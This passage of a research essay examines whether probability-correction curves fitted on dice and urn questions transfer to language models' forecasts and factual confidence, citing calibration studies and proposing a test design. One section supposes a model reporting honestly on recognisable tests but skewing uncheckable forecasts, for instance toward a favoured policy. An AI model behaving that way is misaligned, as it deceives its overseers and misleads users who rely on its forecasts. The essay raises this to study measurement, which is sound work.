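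Fitting a curve for inflation forecasts, for example, requires events for which the model's belief is known even though the true chance isn't. The splitting method used for Paris temperatures can provide them. Suppose a model is equally willing to bet that inflation will be above or below 2.8%, and, if inflation is below 2.8%, equally willing to bet that it will be above or below 2.1%. Its belief that inflation will be below 2.1% must then be 25%, provided its beliefs sum to one. If it reports 34% for that event, its slope for inflation is 0.6, the same as for dice. If it reports 29%, the slope is about 0.8 and the dice curve would overcorrect.

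This method works even if the model chooses by comparing the numbers it would have stated, which would invalidate matching with an urn. Both bets concern inflation, so if the same rising curve relates the model's beliefs to its stated numbers for both, equal numbers imply equal beliefs. Rounding the numbers would make the result less precise. The bill is harder to split because it either passes or fails, but the researcher could split the number of votes in favour.

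Gutierrez and Kemel also describe belief hedging, which uses three outcomes of which exactly one will happen. The researcher elicits a probability for each outcome and for each pair. Suppose the distortion is a straight line on the probability scale, r = t + s × b. The three beliefs sum to one, so they average 1/3, and the beliefs in the three pairs average 2/3, whatever the individual beliefs are. This gives

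average report for single outcomes = t + s/3,
average report for pairs = t + 2s/3,

and s is three times the difference. For example, a model gives three ranges of inflation 58%, 34% and 19%, which average 37%. In separate conversations it gives the three pairs 81%, 66% and 42%, which average 63%. Then s = 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 and t = 0.11, and the corrected beliefs are 60%, 30% and 10%. An event and its complement can't reveal a slope in this way, but three outcomes can.

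These methods answer the objection about sources, but they also make the dice unnecessary, because a researcher who can fit a curve for inflation from questions about inflation doesn't need one fitted on dice. Comparing the curves is still useful. If a given model's curves for inflation, elections and dice turn out alike, the researcher has some grounds for using the dice curve on a subject where splitting is impractical. Neither the methods nor the comparison changes g, so the corrected 60%, 30% and 10% may all still be wrong about inflation.

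### Noise, wording and comparison

Even if f is the same for dice and politics, a difference in noise can make it look different. Suppose the model believes 90% and reports it with no distortion except random noise in log-odds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, as it might for an urn, the reports average 90%. If the standard deviation is 1, which is more plausible when the model reaches a different view of the bill each time it reasons, they average 87%. The noisier reports seem compressed because the same shift in log-odds moves a 90% report further down than up. Averaging in log-odds, or taking the median, removes this problem.

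The dice questions and the forecasts also need to use the same sampling settings. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that the spread of a model's answers depends on the temperature and on rules that exclude unlikely tokens, both of which the user chooses. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no tokens excluded. For the correction curve, using the same settings for both matters more than using these particular ones.

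Wording is harder to hold constant because a question about a bill can't use the same words as a question about an urn. Earlier experiments found that the order of the information, a stray number or a mention of costs can shift a model's answers, and a political question comes with a lot of context. The researcher can at least write the urn questions in the style of the forecasts, with the same length and answer format and some irrelevant background.

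Asking the two kinds of question together may also affect the answers. Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people avoided vague bets when they evaluated vague and clear bets together, but the effect seemed to disappear when each person evaluated only one kind. If models behave similarly, dice questions and forecasts belong in separate conversations. This separation isn't possible with matching, which presents the urn and the bill together.

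### Sincerity where nobody can check

In the scoring-rule experiment by Offerman and colleagues, participants had the same reason to be careful about stock prices as about dice, because the experimenters could score both. Experimenters have no such check on a forecast about 2040 or about what would have happened under a different policy. The dice curve applies to these forecasts only if the model reports the same way whether or not its answers can be scored.

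A curve fitted on dice may not hold for unknown events if the model recognises dice questions as tests. Suppose it reports its estimates exactly on tests but multiplies their log-odds by 0.6 everywhere else. The dice curve is then a straight line with a slope of 1, so the researcher does not correct a report of 71% on an unknown event, although the model's estimate is 82%. A partial remedy is to hide the known chance in ordinary work. For example, a user could ask the model to sort 400 invoices, 48 of which contain errors, and then ask how likely a randomly chosen invoice is to contain one.

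Disguising known-chance questions doesn't help if the model skews only the answers that nobody can check, because known-chance events always have checkable answers. For example, a model might add one unit of log-odds to any forecast that favours a certain policy, but only if no outcome will expose the error. It would report a belief of 60% as 80%, yet answer every question about urns and invoices correctly. More urn and invoice questions would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong curve. Resolved forecasting questions work better, to the extent that the model can't tell them from questions that will never resolve.

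Either failure can occur without a plan to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein describe training on human ratings as essentially making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Raters can mark down a wrong report when the question has a known answer, but otherwise they can reward only what sounds right to them. This training could therefore give a model one f for checkable questions and another for the rest.

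Imitation could have the same effect. Keeling and Street quote a warning by Lin and colleagues that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A model might imitate a careful statistics student when asked about an urn and a television pundit when asked about the bill. A curve fitted on its dice answers would then describe the student's calibration and might not hold for its answers about the bill.

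### Is there a belief to recover?

The equation r = f(b) assumes that a model has a degree of confidence b, which philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute 75% confidence to a model generally mean it literally, that the existence of such credences in language models is plausible but unproven, and that current methods may fail to measure them even if they exist.

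The argument that models have credences is that credences might best explain what models can do. A model that finds its way through a simulated building from text alone may have graded expectations about where the rooms are. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Researchers can also train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model holds that information as a belief. A true-or-false marker would also not be a degree of confidence, and the correction curve needs a quantity that can be 82% on one question and 60% on another.

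Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement apply to every kind of probability report. A stated number is one of several the model might have given. Repeated sampling deals with that, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect credences. Token probabilities depend on wording, and adding up the probabilities of words that share a meaning, as in Dixon's medical example, doesn't fully solve this. If a model is asked whether a film had a certain director and puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", there is no obvious rule for combining the two into one credence.

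A researcher could use dice questions to find such a rule, by recording which mixtures of "Yes" and "probably" a model produces when the chance is 90% and reading the same mixtures as 90% elsewhere. This would answer the complaint that no rule exists, but it gives no reason to think that a rule found with urns also holds for films.

Herrmann and Levinstein are more hopeful. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, since a system may track the truth as a means to predicting text well, just as evolution produced truth-tracking animals without aiming at truth. They set four criteria for a belief-like representation, all of them matters of degree:

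- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of probability and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: researchers can decode it in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Uniformity is close to the assumption of a common f, applied to a model's internal activity instead of its reports. The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein cite is mildly unfavourable to it. In a study by Marks and Tegmark, the internal direction that separated true from false differed even between plain and negated sentences about cities. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work, probes identified true statements of common facts more than 80% of the time, but only 40% to 60% of the time once the statements included negations. Those results came from older models and simple probes, and they expect better methods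 to find more uniformity.

A researcher could test the criterion of use directly by finding an internal quantity that follows the stated chance in urn questions, raising it artificially, and checking whether the model's reports about urns rise. The researcher would then raise the same quantity while the model makes its forecast about the bill. If the forecast rises by the amount predicted from f, the two questions probably share a b. If the forecast doesn't change, the model may well be using something else for the bill.

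One could avoid the question of inner states by defining belief through choice, as many economists do. On that view, the model's credence in the bill is whatever probability explains its bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that models had stable enough preferences for this approach, since models did little beyond producing text. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so there is more behaviour to study, but the bets in the experiments described earlier still changed with the wording.

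If a model's answers to urn questions and its forecasts don't reflect a common quantity, a formula that moves a report of 79% to 90% only makes the forecast more extreme, without recovering any belief behind it. Only forecasting questions with known outcomes could show whether the formula improves forecasts.

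## Does anything learned from chance events carry over to a model's factual uncertainty?

The evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging. In the experiments closest to a direct test, researchers train a confidence measure on one kind of uncertainty and test it on another, or apply a correction from one factual subject to another. Some of these transfers work, but often because they lower the model's confidence on all questions.

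### Training on artificial uncertainty

Strong models' errors on dice questions are too small to be worth measuring. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) addresses the same problem with factual questions. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state and give the probability that its answer is right. A probe's training data must include some wrong answers. If the model gets nearly every training question right, the probe learns to give a high probability every time, even on hard questions that the model gets wrong.

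Their solution was to damage the model temporarily:

1. They collected 1,000 easy questions on science and common sense. Each of the three models they studied answered more than 90% of them correctly.
2. They made a worse copy of each model in one of two ways. Dropout switches off random parts of the network. Unlearning trains the model to do worse on chosen questions.
3. They trained a probe on the damaged copy's internal states, using whether each of its answers was right.
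4. They applied the probe to the undamaged model on two harder tests, GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The probes read the internal state either before or after the model answered, so three models, two tests and two positions gave 12 settings. The baseline in each was a probe trained on the undamaged model.

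Hager and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the mean squared error between the reported probabilities and the outcomes (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and reporting 50% every time scores 0.25. They also measured the AUROC, which depends only on how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones, not on the size of the probabilities.

The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of training beat the baseline. Its last row comes from a separate experiment on ambiguous questions.

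| Source of uncertainty in training | Better Brier score | Better AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Unlearning | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Ambiguous questions | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Some of the gains from dropout were large. For Llama on GPQA, with the probe applied to the state after the answer, the Brier score fell from 0.494 to 0.227. But Llama got only 25% of these questions right, so almost anything that lowered the probe's confidence would have improved the Brier score. The AUROC also got worse, falling from 0.685 to 0.624. The dropout probes beat a constant report of 50% in only four of the 12 settings.

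An easier test also suggests that dropout mostly lowered confidence. Phi-4 answered 98% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly, yet the dropout probe that read its state before the answer was off by 27 percentage points on average. The unlearning probes matched or beat the baseline in five of the six settings on the easy questions, so they had learned more than to lower confidence across all questions. The 1,000 training questions included 500 that the researchers had not tried to make the model forget, which may have helped the probes tell the two kinds apart.

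Transfer also depended on how the researchers caused the uncertainty. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different words, worked better than dropout in the layers that process each word's representation separately. In one setting, the Brier scores were 0.267 and 0.550 respectively (lower is better). Heavier dropout improved transfer up to a point, then worsened it as the damaged copy's internal states grew less like the original's.

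### Ambiguous questions are a poor substitute for dice

Ambiguous questions are the closest this study comes to chance events. Their uncertainty comes from the question, so more knowledge would not help a model remove it. Hager and colleagues point out that unanswerable questions are easy to write, such as whether a coin someone has just flipped landed on heads. But their experiment used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Wikipedia questions labeled for ambiguity. A hypothetical example is asking when a film came out if it opened in different years in different countries.

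All eight improvements in the Brier score were for Llama and Gemma. For Phi-4, the probes trained on ambiguity did worse than the baseline in all four settings. Hager and colleagues conclude that identifying ambiguous questions is too different a task from identifying wrong answers.

That is only a weak warning for the dice procedure. An ambiguous question has no known chance, and its label is only a yes or a no, whereas an urn can supply a target of 10%, 50% or 90%. These probes also predicted whether a question was ambiguous, while the dropout probes predicted whether an answer was right. Either difference could explain the worse results.

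A probe can use thousands of numbers from inside the model, while a correction curve uses only the model's stated probability. The probe may also pick up patterns that hold only for its training questions, as the dice probe that failed on new dice probably did. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether two kinds of uncertainty look alike inside a model, but it doesn't show whether the model turns them into stated probabilities in the same way.

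### Confidence in facts usually errs upward

If dice questions reveal a distortion in a model's reports, it may well be compression toward 50%. Correcting for this makes reports more extreme, but current models' confidence in their factual answers is often too extreme already. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in most of its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

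Correcting GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% with a dice curve that has a slope of 0.6 in log-odds would raise it to 99.8%. The same problem occurred in the earlier example, where a correction moved 71% to 82% for events that happen 70% of the time, but here the report is much too high even before the correction.

Overconfident reports can still be informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The probabilities of success it gave were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it went on to resolve. A curve fitted to its results on similar conjectures could lower these probabilities while keeping most of their ranking.

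Some evidence also suggests that part of the error in a model's factual confidence arises when the model reports it, which is the kind of error a correction curve is meant to undo. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, studied a model that was right only about a third of the time but stated an average confidence of 93% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong. They trained it with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is the quadratic scoring rule with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, so the model still does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

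The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed. Guo and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after training and concluded that the untrained model already contained a signal about its reliability, and that training mainly improved how its last layers turned that signal into a number. But all of this training used factual questions. A test of transfer would apply the same reward to urn draws and then measure the model's confidence in facts. The work on calibration fine-tuning, which taught models to draw from stated distributions, did not include this measurement.

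### Guesses and facts in one test

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, come closest to comparing chance-like and factual questions in one format. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others tested calculation, spatial reasoning and the recall of exact words from well-known books.

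A model with no information about four options should report 25%, as it would for one face of a fair four-sided die. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst overall Brier score (0.367), was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall ones. Nearly all its reports were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. A researcher who saw only its answers about kiosks would conclude that its confidence needed no reduction.

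This is weak evidence about a whole curve because it covers only one level of chance, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess among four options. The unknowable questions also weren't pure chance, since the better models answered correctly far more often than the roughly 25% they reported. Their reports may have left out information that helped them answer.

The direction of the error differs between models too. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the two best Brier scores (0.103), was underconfident in all four categories. Making its reports more extreme might have improved them, but the same correction would have made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's factual reports worse.

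### When higher confidence means a worse answer

Some models are more confident when they are wrong. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models with four to eight billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The questions covered common facts, true but surprising facts, and plausible inventions such as a syndrome that doesn't exist. Confidence was moderate on facts the models got right and highest when they made up an answer about an invention. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about a third of the time. The paper gives no table or full protocol for this result, and the models are small, so stronger models may not behave the same way.

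Larger models can show the reversal on a narrow task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying an author's age. Confidence fell as accuracy rose for the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models, and was unrelated to accuracy for two of the others.

A rising correction curve keeps the reports in the same order, so it cannot repair a reversed ranking. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes a short proof that any strictly rising correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

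Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in half its answers and gets 40% of those right. It reports 60% confidence in the other half and gets 70% of those right.

| Correction | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.355 |
| Best curve that never falls | 55% | 55% | 0.248 |
| Best curve of any shape | 40% | 70% | 0.225 |

The best correction curve that never falls assigns every answer the same probability, so it removes the overconfidence by ignoring what the model reported. Someone with enough scored answers could fit a falling curve instead. They could get a falling curve from dice only if the model reported lower probabilities for more likely outcomes, which would be strange for a model that can count balls in an urn.

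Token probabilities may rank answers correctly by reliability even when stated confidence doesn't. Mason and Anand used the spread of these probabilities to separate questions with known answers from ones likely to produce made-up answers, and got an AUROC of 0.757. But the ranking reversed for citations, because the models invented references fluently and were less certain when recalling real ones.

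Even when the overall ranking is correct, answers with the same reported probability can differ greatly in accuracy. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether the model Qwen3-8B's answers were right. On computer-security questions where the predictor gave 70% to 80%, its average was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time. But the model was right only 50% of the time when its written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% in the remaining cases. A curve that uses only the reported probability has to give answers with the same report the same number, whichever group they are in.

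Fedorova and colleagues also found that correcting for features of the reasoning improved calibration across topics, even when the correction had no information about the topic. This suggests that errors depend partly on how a model reasons and not only on the subject, which gives some hope that what is learned from chance events will transfer to factual questions. It also suggests using chance questions that lead the model to weigh incomplete evidence, because a question it can solve by division probably produces different reasoning from a question about computer security.

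### Moving a correction between factual subjects

How well an ordinary recalibration curve transfers from one factual subject to another is a rough guide to how well a dice curve could transfer to factual questions, since two factual subjects have more in common with each other than either has with dice. It isn't a strict upper limit, because a curve fitted to scored answers also reflects how often the model is wrong in that subject, and a dice curve doesn't.

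Afrin and Shihab ran the largest test of this kind, with 1,176 transfers. Language models acted as judges, stating the probability that another model's answer was correct in eight subjects, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The main results come from 448 transfers among eight small judges, whose uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.414. In this test, temperature scaling means Platt scaling without the shift.

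| Correction | Scored answers used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other subject | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Pooled from all other subjects | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same subject | −0.171 | 9% |

Corrections fitted to sixteen answers from the right subject did slightly better than those fitted to pooled answers from all the other subjects, and were harmful about half as often. Platt scaling transferred less well than temperature scaling. Small samples hurt it, since its slope fell almost to zero in about a fifth of the fits. Part of the reason is also probably that its shift reflects how often answers were right in the original subject, so a version that uses only the slope is worth testing for dice.

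In the main experiment, borrowed corrections could easily improve the uncorrected reports, which scored worse than a constant 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from a much better Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling borrowed from another subject worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the same subject improved it by the same amount on average and never made it worse. This result comes from only one strong judge, but strong models' reports contain the most information that a poor correction could lose.

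Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new subject without scored answers from it or some further assumption. Two subjects could have questions and reports that look the same, but with answers that are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. A method that sees no scored answers from either must give the same corrected probability in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. The proof also applies to a curve fitted on dice questions, however many there are.

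*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt curves on each of three datasets, applied them to the others, and found improvements for every pair. A curve from another dataset sometimes beat one from the same dataset, provided the model's confidence erred in the same direction on both. Dice and factual questions may not meet this condition if the model's reports are compressed on dice and overconfident on facts.

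Transfer can depend on direction, even between two sets of arithmetic problems. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, curves fitted on the school-level problems of GSM8K helped on a harder version, but curves fitted on the harder version generally hurt on GSM8K. A likely reason is that a curve fitted on harder problems predicts too many mistakes on easier ones.

Results from more elaborate methods are mixed. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate calibrator on mathematics, and it stayed well calibrated on factual questions. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes transferred between similar datasets but not reliably among factual recall, logic and mathematics.

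All these studies compare confidence with correctness, so a failure could come from the model's beliefs or from its reporting. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked at reporting more directly, using two measures that don't depend on whether the model's claim is true. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and recorded hedges such as "I think". They then sampled more answers to each question and took the share that didn't contradict the original claim as the model's internal confidence in it.

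If a model always used a hedge for the same level of confidence, a researcher could learn the hedge's meaning on one dataset and apply it to another. For all 13 models, applying a meaning learned on another dataset worked less well than learning it on the same one. The average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that models don't report confidence in one fixed way across subjects. However, the evidence covers only verbal hedges, and numerical reports may be more consistent. Agreement among samples is also only a stand-in for belief, since a model can repeat the same guess every time.

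### How to test transfer directly

The missing experiment would fit a curve to a model's probability reports about dice rolls, then use it to correct the same model's reports on questions whose answers the researcher can check. Every question could ask for the probability that a statement is true, such as that the next ball from an urn is red, that a bill became law by a certain date, or that a river flows through a certain city. The sampling settings and the amount of reasoning allowed should also stay the same.

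The researcher would first fit the correction curve on several chance devices, including urns seen only through a partial sample, and check it on others. If the slope is close to 1, the experiment ends there, because the correction would change almost nothing. The stated probabilities of many strong models may be unsuitable for the experiment for this reason. If the correction doesn't help on new devices, its failure on factual questions would be weak evidence about whether corrections transfer from chance to facts.

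The test questions would be forecasts that resolved after the model's training data ended, with no web search, and factual statements of which about half are false. The researcher would analyse the two groups separately and compare four versions of each report:

- The uncorrected report.
- The report corrected with the dice curve.
- The report after a fixed adjustment that the researcher chose beforehand, such as multiplying its log-odds by √3.
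- The report after recalibration on the outcomes of other questions from the same domain.

The fixed adjustment helps rule out luck as the explanation for an improvement. If a model happens to be underconfident, almost any stretching will improve its reports, whether or not the adjustment was learned from dice. The recalibrated version shows how much a curve could improve the reports when fitted to outcomes from the right domain. Fitting it on 16, 50 and 500 outcomes would also show how many scored questions it needs to match the dice curve.

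For each question, the researcher would calculate the gain in Brier score from the correction,

D = (r − y)² − (d − y)²,

where r is the uncorrected report, d is the corrected one and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × s²/δ²

questions, where s is the standard deviation of D.

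The table gives n for an invented, favourable case in which the model's beliefs are perfectly calibrated, its reports have no noise, and the dice slope holds exactly for the test questions. Chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are equally common.

| Slope on dice | Average gain in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0072 | 560 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 14,000 |

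Mild distortions are hardly worth testing for, since detecting a tiny gain would take thousands of questions. Even a slope of 0.6 requires 560 independent questions in each group, and questions about the same election aren't independent. If the gains for questions in the same set of ten have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,060.

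It can be harder for the dice correction to beat the fixed adjustment than to beat the uncorrected reports. With a dice slope of 0.6, the dice correction is almost the same as the fixed adjustment, which multiplies log-odds by √3. With a slope of 0.8, the dice multiplier is 1.25, and about 1,800 questions would be enough to detect its advantage in the same favourable case. A researcher with several models could instead check whether those with flatter dice curves also need a larger multiplier on real questions, a pattern the fixed adjustment can't predict.

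The clearest evidence against the usefulness of dice would be a curve that works on new devices but doesn't improve forecasts or factual reports, even though recalibration on outcomes does. The sample has to be large enough to detect the expected gain of 0.0072. With a slope of 0.6 and 560 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain extends about 0.005 to either side, so an observed gain of zero would rule out a gain of that size.

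Such a result would have two possible explanations. The model might report forecasts differently from dice, or it might report both the same way but have badly calibrated beliefs about the world. A researcher could tell these apart by adding questions about quantities such as inflation and measuring the model's reporting slope on them with the splitting method from the previous section. If that slope matches the one for dice, the curve has transferred and the model's beliefs are badly calibrated. If the slope is close to 1, the model's reports on inflation contain little distortion for the curve to correct, so the curve has not transferred.
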